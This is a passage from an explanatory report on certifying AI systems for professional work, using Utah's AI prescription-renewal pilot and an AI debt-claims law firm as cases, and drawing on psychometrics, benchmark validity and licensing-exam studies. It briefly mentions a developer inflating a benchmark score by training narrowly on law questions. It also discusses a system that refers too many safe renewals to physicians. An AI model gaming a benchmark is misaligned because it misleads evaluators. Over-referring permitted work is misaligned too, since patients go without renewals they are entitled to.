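Even a questionnaire written for models rather than humans can pass the usual checks of reliability and still predict very little about behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested one with 300 items on habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding needless disclaimers. The 25 models answered consistently, and their answers formed five stable factors. Yet the average correlation between a model's description of itself and human ratings of its behaviour was only .09, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18.

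Exam answers, unlike questionnaire answers, are right or wrong, and the evidence on exams is more mixed. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models' answers can preserve much of the questions' order of difficulty for people, though how much varies by subject and test. The absolute difficulty values match those for people less well. In one example, the typical error was 1.90 on a scale where every question lay between −2 and 2.

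Invariance can also fail among models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how models answered translated questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark. It found that 21% of the questions functioned differently in Spanish than in English, and 69% did in Swahili. Poor translation may explain part of this, but a clinic with Spanish-speaking patients should not assume that a model's score on an English exam holds in Spanish. Sühr and colleagues also note in their 2025 paper that MMLU has 1,763 law questions but only 303 on chemistry. A developer could therefore raise a model's average score by training it on law, without improving any more general ability.

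Even if an exam were perfectly invariant between people and AI models, the validity coefficient measured in people would not carry over to models. The exam might measure pharmacology equally well in doctors and in models, while most of the models' mistakes on the job came from misreading photographs of pill bottles. A certifier who has checked an exam directly against the job performance of AI systems does not need this invariance, because the resulting forecast does not depend on how people score.

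### The general factor in AI benchmarks

There is good evidence on the other side. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, and one hidden variable, a *general factor*, can often account for most of the differences in their scores. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that this factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance across 591 models and 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

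The pattern also holds for tests that imitate paid work. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied a July 2026 leaderboard on which 96 model configurations had scores for all twelve benchmarks. Four of these were "economic" benchmarks, including GDPval, a set of tasks modelled on professional work. Zhu predicted each economic score from the average of the other eleven benchmarks and explained 77% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of about .88.

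That is more than twice as high as any revised coefficient for hiring people, and it supports using exams as a first screen. A model with poor exam scores will probably do poorly on realistic tasks too. But doing well on a benchmark is different from doing a job well, and the two correlations describe very different groups. The leaderboard mixes older and newer models, and release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor. After Zhu adjusted every score for date, that factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true drop could be zero. Among systems released together, exam scores may be a much weaker guide to which one is best.

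Checking benchmarks against each other is also somewhat circular. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) observes that researchers have validated few benchmarks, if any, so a new one can agree closely with an old one that is invalid. The general factor might partly reflect model size and training data. People's scores on mental tests also share a general factor, yet general mental ability correlates with job performance at only .22 to .31.

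### Whether benchmarks predict real use

Many AI benchmarks are published without evidence of *construct validity*, meaning that the benchmark measures what its name suggests. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any such evidence. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

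Evidence for the *predictive validity* of AI benchmarks, the ability of their scores to forecast later or external results, is uneven. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 models on popular benchmarks of common sense and on eight tasks that require it, such as recognising sarcasm. Adding the benchmark scores to model size and scores on unrelated tests gave a strong and consistent improvement in predictions for only two tasks, one about characters with false beliefs and one about whether a series of physical events is plausible. Versions of the benchmarks with ambiguous or flawed questions removed or rewritten predicted no better. All eight tasks were multiple-choice tests, so the study does not show whether the benchmarks predict performance in a workplace.

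Agreement between measures of AI performance seems to weaken when people are involved. *TRUEBench* (2025) ranked models on office-assistant tasks, and its rankings correlated above .9 with two difficult exams but at .74 with the votes of users comparing answers. *ChatBench* (2025) gave the same questions to models alone and to people working with those models, and the accuracy of the models working alone did not predict the accuracy of the pairs. This matters for Utah's prescription system, which depends on what patients choose to tell it.

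*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and concluded that benchmark success is often a weak proxy for the outcomes people wanted. A collection of cases can show that such failures happen, but not how often. Nobody seems to have published an AI equivalent of the US Employment Service studies, which would compare exam scores for a set of systems with independent judgments of their ordinary professional work.

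### Ten systems are too few

Suppose a certifier runs that study with ten systems and finds a correlation of .5. To get a confidence interval, statisticians first convert r to a quantity that is roughly normally distributed:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

For r = .5 this gives z ≈ 0.549. The standard error is 1/√(n − 3), which for ten systems is 1/√7 ≈ 0.378. The 95% interval for z is therefore 0.549 ± 1.96 × 0.378, or −0.19 to 1.29, which corresponds to correlations from about −.19 to .86. The exam might be slightly misleading, useless, or a better predictor than any test in personnel selection.

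With 25 systems, the interval would be .13 to .75. Narrowing it to about .39 to .59 would take roughly 215 independent systems, and several versions of one base model are not independent. No profession is likely to use that many independent AI systems.

Published correlations often rest on very small samples. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) correlates its measures with outside benchmarks using seven to ten models each. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only .04 between a coding test and a hard knowledge test. The analysis required as few as five models per pair, and with five models the interval around .04 would run from −.87 to .89, too wide to be good evidence against a general factor. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), Wan and colleagues built benchmarks for particular occupations and found an encouraging average rank correlation of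 .67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations, though a single correlation of that size from ten models has an interval of roughly .07 to .91.

High scores lower validity further. If the systems studied are all strong, and their exam scores vary half as much as scores across the full range of systems, a correlation of .5 shrinks to about .28, according to the range restriction formula applied in reverse. Chance also matters more when scores are close together. A system that would answer 96% of all possible questions correctly can easily score anywhere from 94% to 98% on a 500-question exam. If the systems' true scores have a standard deviation of only one percentage point, this noise alone would reduce a correlation of .5 to about .38.

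### One certificate, many copies

Suppose a hospital network has 1,000 posts to fill, and 5% of the candidates who pass its tests are unfit. If it hires 1,000 different people, about 50 will be unfit, and almost always between 35 and 65. If it installs 1,000 copies of one certified system, it relies on one set of tests for every post, with a 95% chance that no copy is unfit and a 5% chance that all of them are. The average is 50 in both cases, but only the copies can fail everywhere at once.

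Copies of a fit system still share their particular mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running on the same model made forecasts, and their errors correlated at about .68. The number of independent forecasters that n copies are worth is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. For ten copies this is 10 / (1 + 9 × .68) ≈ 1.4. Asking another copy for a second opinion therefore adds very little.

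Using a different company's model gives limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A model used to judge others also overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted the wrong answers that it would have given too.

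Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how independence is defined and which models and questions are included. Two good doctors will also make some of the same mistakes on a misleading case. The objection is fair for comparisons between different models, but weaker for exact copies of one model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that when every decision-maker adopts the same algorithm, their decisions as a group can get worse, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each of them alone.

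But copying also helps the certifier, because a mistake in one clinic is evidence about every clinic that runs the same version in the same way. Experience therefore accumulates much faster than it would for a single new doctor, and one correction can reach every clinic.

### What carries over

Personnel selection methods do not depend on the candidate being human. *Job analysis*, the systematic study of what a job consists of, is as useful for a prescription system as for a pharmacist. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from the exact claim a test should support, because the further the claim is from the test, the more evidence it needs. A test on a sample of past renewals is close to the claim that a system can renew prescriptions for those drugs, but much further from the claim that it practises medicine competently.

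The need to test a representative sample of the job's tasks also applies to AI, and it matters more there because an AI system may lack the skills that the test leaves out. Bean and colleagues found that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever data was easiest to get, while 17.1% used any random sampling. Their example is a mathematics competition that bans calculators, where the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's results on those problems would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

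Standard conditions still allow fair comparisons, but for AI they should include deliberate variation. Human exams rarely ask the same question in several wordings, but Wu and colleagues found that every model did worse when physicians changed case details that should not have affected the advice.

Certifiers can still check test results against outcomes. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes ranking AI agents by how well their results hold up on new cases, rather than by their average on the original test. Even a certifier with only one system can measure that system's work directly. If the system handles 475 of 500 randomly chosen renewals correctly, its true accuracy is probably between 93% and 97%. This estimate requires no assumptions about people or other models, but it applies only to the version tested and to requests like those in the sample.

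The human coefficients do not carry over to AI because they describe people who had trained for a job, most of whom had already been hired. Researchers would have to estimate a coefficient for AI from systems doing the job, and estimate it again as new models replaced the ones they had studied.

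## Defining the role and the measure of good performance

Before anyone can check a test against job performance, someone must write down what the job involves and what counts as doing it well. Personnel psychologists begin with a *job analysis*, in which they list the tasks and record how often each comes up, how much damage an error could do, and what someone must know to avoid one. The US federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures ask employers to explain why they consider a task important. Acceptable reasons include the time it takes, its difficulty, its frequency and the consequences of error.

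The Guidelines may not last much longer. The Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that they are unlawful because they encourage race-conscious decisions, and OPM, the federal personnel office, has since removed references to them from its regulations. But that dispute concerns discrimination law, and job analysis does not depend on its outcome.

The task list needs separate columns for how often each task arises and how much harm a mistake could cause. If a task arises in only one request in 200 but a mistake on it could kill someone, it deserves more of the certifier's attention than most routine work.

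### Two job analyses

Doctronic's proposal to the Utah Department of Commerce already contains most of a task list for prescription renewals. The system first queries Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, and hands the case to a clinician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then works through eight steps, including confirming what the drug is for and checking whether it still works.

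The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full medical record might add to a dispensing record, such as kidney tests, a recent pregnancy, or a discharge summary showing that a hospital stopped a drug that still appears active in the pharmacy's records. The table below groups the tasks. Its frequencies and harms are illustrative, and a certifier would replace the frequencies with counts from past requests and the harms with ratings by several clinicians.

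**Renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions**

| Task | How often | What an error could do | Knowledge and information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the patient, drug and dose to the latest prescription | Every request | Supply the wrong drug or an outdated dose | Proof of identity, label, dispensing record |
| Ask about symptoms, side effects and whether the drug works | Every request | Miss bleeding in a patient on a blood thinner | Warning signs for each drug and how patients describe them |
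| Check other medicines and allergies | Every request | Allow a dangerous interaction | A full list of medicines, including those sold without a prescription |
| Check blood tests | Some drugs | Continue a drug that failing kidneys cannot clear | Which tests each drug needs, and recent results |
| Notice a pregnancy or new diagnosis | Few requests | Harm a fetus or worsen the new condition | The medical record, or a well-chosen question |
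| Renew, refuse or hand over | Every request | Supply an unsafe drug, or leave a patient without a needed one | Clinical judgment, and what information is missing |

Garfield.Law, the English firm that recovers unpaid debts, is a model for the legal role. Clients upload invoices and contracts, and the system generates documents and handles correspondence, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. The service covers debts of up to £10,000.

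The work can change partway through a case. The Law Gazette reported that a freelancer used Garfield to claim unpaid fees from a hospitality business, which responded with a counterclaim. The freelancer also used Garfield to challenge the counterclaim, but the firm brought in a barrister shortly before the trial. The freelancer won £7,000 after a three-hour hearing. Answering a counterclaim needs its own row in the table because a client who loses on a counterclaim can end up owing money.

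**Preparing small debt claims**

| Task | How often | What an error could do | Knowledge and information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out who owes what | Every claim | Pursue the wrong company or the wrong sum | Contract law, invoices, record of payments |
| Check the time limit for suing | Every claim | Lose a valid claim | Limitation rules and the date each payment fell due |
| Write reminders and formal demands | Nearly every claim | Sour a business relationship or break court rules | Rules on conduct before a claim |
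| Draft and issue the claim | Debts still unpaid after the letters | Waste the court fee, or sue someone who owes nothing | Court forms and the facts that prove the debt |
| Answer a defence or counterclaim | Contested claims | Leave the client owing money | Law on the dispute, and evidence the client may not have uploaded |
| Prepare for a hearing | Few claims | Lose a claim the client should have won | Court procedure and witness evidence |

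### From a task list to a scope of practice

For each row, the certifier decides whether the system may do the task alone, may do it only with a person's approval, or must leave it to a person. The decision depends on how bad an error could be and whether the system has the information to avoid it. A certificate for debt claims might let the system send payment reminders without approval but require a solicitor to approve each claim before it goes to court. The system would have to leave every counterclaim to a person. The certificate could also rule out legal research. According to The Legal AI Index's *Garfield.Law*, Garfield's system does not propose case law because of the high risk that it would invent some.

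For prescriptions, the degree of independence should vary by drug. Vitamin D needs none of the safeguards that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed for apixaban in May 2026. Before every apixaban refill, Doctronic's system would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days. The patient would have to see a physician at about day 90, and a physician would review the case twice a year after that. The system could not release the drug without current lab results. The office also proposed removing flecainide, the heart-rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list.

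Exclusions work better as lists than as categories. According to the same memorandum, Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs excludes any that require routine laboratory monitoring, but the memorandum also calls for lab results before the system renews apixaban or the diuretic chlorthalidone. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) identifies two more drugs on the list that need blood tests for safe use, one for the thyroid and one for heart failure. A certificate that named each drug and its required tests would reveal such conflicts before they affected a patient.

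Rules for when the system must hand over a case should be just as specific. The system in Utah must pass a case to a physician if it "presents clinical complexity", according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Two physicians could easily disagree about which cases are complex, but they would probably agree about whether a patient had reported black stools.

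Even a precise rule fails if the system lacks the facts to trigger it. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, a rule requiring the system to hand over patients with abnormal kidney tests does not help a patient whose results it cannot retrieve. The rule would have to cover missing results too, and the certificate should state who receives these cases and how quickly they must respond.

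### Certifying the product as configured

Doctronic's renewal service combines a language model with a set of questions, software that reads photographs, a link to Surescripts, a drug list and handover rules. Adding the proposed bleeding questions would change what happens to patients on apixaban even if the model stayed the same. A certificate for the model alone would not reflect such changes. It would also seem to cover any other product that used the model, including one with no drug list.

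The certifier should therefore test and certify the configured product, and record the version of each part. Utah's agreement is similarly limited to the renewal service, and excludes the general health chatbot and video visits with physicians that Doctronic also offers on its website.

One product can still run under different conditions. The Utah Office recommended that Doctronic ask patients, on their first or second visit, to let it retrieve their medical records or to book a free video appointment, but patients could decline both. The system would then have full records for some patients and only a dispensing history for others. A good average result could hide poor decisions in the second group, so the certifier would need separate results for each group.

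### The criterion problem

Psychologists call the difficulty of finding a good criterion, or measure of job performance, the *criterion problem*. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, describes several ways a measure can go wrong.

A *deficient* criterion omits part of the job. If physicians review only the renewals that a system approves, they will miss the patients it wrongly refused. The American College of Physicians asked Utah to measure wrong denials as well as wrong approvals and missed problems. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) describes two other groups that an agreement rate omits: patients who cannot use an online service and patients who discover only at the pharmacy that their prescription has lapsed.

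A *contaminated* criterion includes something irrelevant. In SIOP's example, a supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions more highly. A physician's judgment can be contaminated in much the same way if the physician sees an AI system's recommendation first. The reviewer's employer can also influence the judgment. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the judgments for the first five months of results, though the state has begun an independent review.

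A criterion can also include the right parts but weight them badly. An error rate that counts a mistaken vitamin D renewal the same as a mistaken apixaban renewal will mostly reflect performance on whichever drug more patients take.

Even a measure without these faults may be unreliable. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found an average correlation of .65 between different supervisors' ratings of the same employee. This is higher than the older estimates of .5 or .6 that analysts used to correct hiring studies. The figure was .57 for managers and .68 for other employees, so the researchers advise against applying one average to every job.

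Averaging several ratings helps. If a single rating has reliability ρ, the average of k independent ratings has reliability

kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For managers, three raters would raise the reliability from .57 to about .80. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the raters share.

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent figure for physicians who judge the same renewal requests. A certifier could produce one by having two physicians review a few hundred requests without seeing the system's answers or each other's.

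### Agreement, error, harm and outcome

Agreement with a professional is the easiest measure to collect, since a physician who already reviews each renewal produces the data anyway. However, it counts every disagreement as the system's error, even when the professional is wrong. Suppose a physician makes the right yes-or-no decision on 95% of requests. A perfect system would agree with that physician only 95% of the time. A system that agreed 99% of the time would have to share at least four of the physician's five mistakes in every hundred requests.

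Agreement also looks impressive when nearly every case has the same answer. If a physician would renew 95 of 100 requests, a system that renews everything agrees 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the system and the physician each approve a request. For the system that renews everything, both are .95, so kappa is zero. A system that stops three of the physician's five problem cases and two others by mistake agrees on 96 requests, only one more than before, but its chance agreement is .905 and its kappa is about .58. The 97% agreement that Doctronic reports is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many requests the physicians would have refused.

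*Expert-judged error* takes more work to measure because experts must examine the whole case and decide whether the system was wrong and how badly. They may also find that the physician was wrong. In Doctronic's study of urgent-care visits, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Experts who reviewed mismatches preferred the system's diagnosis in 36.1% of them. Utah's reviewers likewise score disagreements between the system and the physician for risk. But experts who review only disagreements will miss cases where the system and the physician agreed on a wrong answer, so they should also review a random sample of agreements.

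Harm matters more than either measure, but serious harm is rare and may appear months later. Even if any harm would have been noticed and reported, 300 renewals without harm are compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 100.

People use the service for the outcomes it brings clients and patients, but those outcomes depend on much besides the system. The freelancer's £7,000 award also depended on the barrister's work and the strength of the claim. A debt service could raise its success rate by turning away contested claims, and a well-prepared claim against a bankrupt company may recover nothing.

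For both roles, the best main criterion is error as judged by experts and weighted by severity. It is available soon after each decision and depends less on luck than outcomes do. Agreement takes little effort to measure, so it can serve as a daily check. A serious harm should prompt an investigation regardless of the average error rate.

### Compared with whom

An error rate of 5% is good or bad only in relation to an alternative, so the certifier has to choose a comparator. The median practitioner is an obvious but demanding choice, since many practitioners who are fit to practise fall below the median. An expert panel with full records sets an even higher standard, which few ordinary services would meet. A practitioner working with AI may soon be the normal alternative, but the study of generalist physicians with an AI assistant showed that this is not always the stronger one. For some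 people, the alternative to the AI system is no service.

Suppose 1,000 patients request renewals, and 950 of the requests are safe to approve and 50 are not. Each option below leads to some unsafe renewals and some needless delays. The delays include safe requests that the system handed to a busy physician. The harm score counts an unsafe renewal as ten times as bad as a delay. All the numbers are invented.

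| Option | Unsafe renewals | Needless delays | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 10 | 40 | 140 |
| Median practitioner | 15 | 30 | 180 |
| Practitioner working with AI | 6 | 20 | 80 |
| Expert panel with full records | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| No appointment for three weeks | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The system passes when compared with the median practitioner or the three-week wait, and fails when compared with the panel or the practitioner working with AI. The result also depends on the weights. If an unsafe renewal were only as bad as a delay, the system would score worse than the median practitioner, at 50 to 45. If it were 30 times as bad, the system would score 340 and the wait 300, so patients would be safer with no service. The certifier should fix the comparator and the weights before seeing any results.

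The score should count delays because caution can also harm patients. Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, cannot get an appointment for three weeks and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke. A system that referred every request would make no unsafe renewals, but it would save no time. Doctronic's system completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic. That share is low, but it shows excessive referral only if many of the remaining requests were safe to renew.

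The choice of comparator has already affected policy in Utah. Critics wanted Doctronic to have access to patients' full medical records. The Utah Office replied that requiring this would hold AI to a standard that several existing services do not meet. Covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may supply an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorisation.

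The Office also acknowledged that this argument is weakened by pharmacists' ability to talk to patients face to face and perhaps remember their history, and that missing records matter most for long-term conditions. It added that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited. The standard of the existing service will remain unknown until someone gives ordinary clinicians the same requests and grades their decisions in the same way.

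The claim that patients would otherwise get nothing also needs checking. Estimates of the share of American adults without a primary care provider range from 9.7% to about 25%, and one estimate for Utah is 22.1%. For these patients, a long wait may be the right comparator. The comparator should be stricter for patients whose own doctor could have renewed the prescription, so a certifier would have to find out how many patients from each group use the service.

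Creditors owed small debts probably often go without a lawyer. LawFuel's *AI Law Firm Scores UK Courtroom First* reports that Garfield has handled about 600 claims worth a little over £500,000, or more than £800 each on average. Many creditors would write off such a sum rather than pay a solicitor to pursue it, so even an imperfect service could leave them better off. But the service would harm people pursued for debts they don't owe, so the certifier has to count wrongful claims as errors too.

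## Stage one: the exam

Most researchers who study medical and bar exams compare exam scores with patient deaths, complaints and professional discipline. These outcomes are closer to the harms a certifier wants to prevent than the supervisor ratings used in the hiring studies.

### Medical exams, deaths and complaints

Norcini and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, studied foreign-trained doctors practising in the United States. About a decade after the national licensing exam, patients of doctors with lower scores had higher mortality.

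A later study, *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025), also covered American graduates. It used the records of 150,907 patients whom 1,744 physicians treated in Pennsylvania hospitals from 2017 to 2019 for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, strokes or chronic lung disease. After adjusting for differences between patients, physicians and hospitals, the researchers found that each additional standard deviation in a physician's exam score was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital (95% interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of the patients died, this amounts to one or two fewer deaths per thousand patients.

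That is a small effect for one patient, but a doctor may treat thousands. The exam captured only a small part of the difference between physicians. Differences between physicians accounted for about 5% of the variation in mortality, enough that a perfect test of physicians could have shown roughly 35% lower odds of death per standard deviation. The result also warrants caution because most of the researchers work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has an interest in showing that the exam works, and because the interval nearly includes no effect. The data also exclude people who never passed the exam, so they cannot show how those people's patients would have fared.

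Canadian researchers compared different parts of an exam, which is more useful to someone designing one. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec through their first 2 to 12 years of practice. The provincial regulators upheld 696 complaints against them, and about one doctor in six had at least one of these.

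The doctors had taken a written exam with two parts. One had about 450 multiple-choice questions, and the other had 36 to 40 clinical problems. Each problem covered only the decisions where a mistake could affect the patient, and examiners penalised omissions as well as wrong actions. The doctors had also taken a practical exam, in which they examined and advised actors playing patients. The table gives the rate of upheld complaints among lower-scoring doctors divided by the rate among doctors who scored two standard deviations higher. A value of 1 means no difference.

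| Part of the exam | All upheld complaints | Complaints about quality of care |
|---|---|---|
| Written: critical decisions | 1.51 | 1.77 |
| Written: multiple choice | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| Practical: communication | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Practical: taking a history and examining | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Practical: diagnosis and management | 1.02 | 1.01 |

The critical-decision problems were the best predictor, even though their scores were much less reliable than the multiple-choice scores (.64 against .91) and lower reliability normally weakens the relationship. The multiple-choice result for quality of care could easily be due to chance. Yet multiple choice counted for three quarters of the written score, because it took three quarters of the time.

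Two parts of the practical exam predicted nothing, so realism alone does not make a test useful. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the critical-decision problems did better because their writers focused on the points where doctors go wrong. The complaint rate rose as decision scores fell from 600 to 450 (the average is 500), but showed no consistent pattern outside that range. If that holds more widely, a very high score adds little information, and a pass mark makes more sense than a ranking.

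British evidence is consistent with this. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance at MRCGP and MRCP(UK) assessments* links low marks in two postgraduate medical exams to later sanctions.

### Bar exams, discipline and rated lawyering

The evidence on lawyers is weaker. Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, studied the public disciplinary records of about 105,000 California lawyers. They estimated that a lawyer who scored 1440, which was the state's pass mark, had an 8.8% chance of discipline over a 35-year career. For a lawyer who scored 1330, which some law school deans had proposed as the new pass mark, the estimate was 19%.

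Anderson and Muller did not have the lawyers' exam scores, so they estimated each one from the average admissions test results at the lawyer's law school. Graduates of less selective schools may also do different work, which matters because most discipline involves lawyers in solo or small practices. As a check, Anderson and Muller used the month of admission to separate people who had probably passed at the first attempt from those who had probably failed before. They estimated discipline rates after 35 years of about 4% for the first group and 12% for the second. This check does not depend on the admissions test, but it still compares people who may have had very different careers.

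*Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) better isolates the effect of the exam. It uses a change in the 1980s, when four states stopped letting some law graduates qualify without the exam. Lawyers who had qualified without it were publicly disciplined at similar rates to other lawyers for the first ten years, at slightly higher rates after that, and at modestly higher rates after twenty years. The similar rates in the first decade are weaker evidence than they seem that skipping the exam did no harm, because California's records show almost no discipline that early in lawyers' careers.

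Public Citizen's *Does the bar exam protect the public or just punish would-be lawyers?* presents a study comparing states' pass marks and lawyer discipline from 2013 to 2018. The study found no evidence that higher pass marks reduced misconduct, but states differ greatly in how readily they discipline lawyers, which could hide a real effect.

Discipline is also a poor measure of ordinary competence, because most mediocre lawyers never face it. Researchers in Nevada compared the first-attempt bar scores of 524 recently admitted lawyers with ratings of their skills, 26 in all, by supervisors, colleagues and judges. A bar score one standard deviation higher went with ratings 2% higher from supervisors, 4% higher from judges and no higher from colleagues. UC Law SF, the law school of some of the researchers, says the scores have little connection to real lawyering skills.

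That may be too harsh, because the raters used a five-point scale and colleagues never gave less than 2.5, so a small change in points can be a large share of the difference between two lawyers. The bar score alone explained up to 12% of the variation in ratings, depending on who gave them. That is a correlation of at most .35, and the better hiring tests have observed correlations of about .3. The lawyers also chose their own raters, who may have been generous to everyone.

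The practical writing tasks were the most realistic part of the Nevada exam, but they explained no more than 3% of the variation. In an earlier study, *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills*, Klein (1983) gave 485 applicants both a bar exam and a two-day test of basic legal tasks, and found that the two measured similar but not identical skills.

Professional exams therefore seem to have some predictive value for people, but not much. All of this evidence comes from people who had also completed years of training.

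### How AI systems have done

Language models began to pass medical and bar exams in early 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273. According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, the researchers who tested it placed it near the 90th percentile of candidates.

*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) showed that this ranking depended heavily on the comparison group. The 90th percentile came from February sittings in Illinois, which include many people who failed the previous July and score well below average. Compared with candidates in a recent July sitting, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on essays. Among first-time candidates, it was at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on essays. If the standard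 is a licensed lawyer, the right comparison is with people who passed, and among them GPT-4 was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on essays. It would still have passed in every state that used the exam.

By late 2026, the leading models score so close to the top of many exams that ranking them by overall score hardly matters. Scores on medical licensing exams are nearly perfect. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the best models score about 88%, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 88.56%, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard. Scores on particular tasks can still separate these systems. The best models get about 92% on spotting legal issues, while none exceeds 84% on analysing the rhetoric of an argument.

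A model can also score well on short questions but do poorly on longer work. In Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, the best general model met every requirement on only 7.1% of realistic legal tasks.

A correct answer can also rest on the wrong legal rule. Descrybe, a legal AI company, tested its own product against ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 bar questions, and graded the reasoning as well as the answers. LawSites' *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that Descrybe's product won. The result is weak evidence because Descrybe ran the test itself, but its method of grading the reasoning is worth copying.

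### When members of the public use the models

An exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it, but patients often leave some out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in an Oxford-led randomised study of 1,298 participants in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name possible causes and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

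The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models. The first two columns of results below show how often each model, working alone, named a relevant condition and how often it chose the right level of care. The last column shows how often a relevant condition came up when participants talked to the model.

| Model | Relevant condition, alone | Right level of care, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation |
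|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

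In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Many participants later left a relevant condition out of their answer even though the model had mentioned it. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

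Exam scores did not reveal these problems. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. Tests in which a language model played the patient did not reveal the problems either. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

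The study used models from 2024, and its participants were not ill. Newer models may ask better questions, but better exam scores would not show that they do. The results also apply only partly to a system like Doctronic's in Utah, which makes the renewal decision itself and asks every patient a set of questions, so less depends on what the patient thinks to mention. The system still has to understand the answers, and a certifier can only test that with real people.

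### Changing the questions

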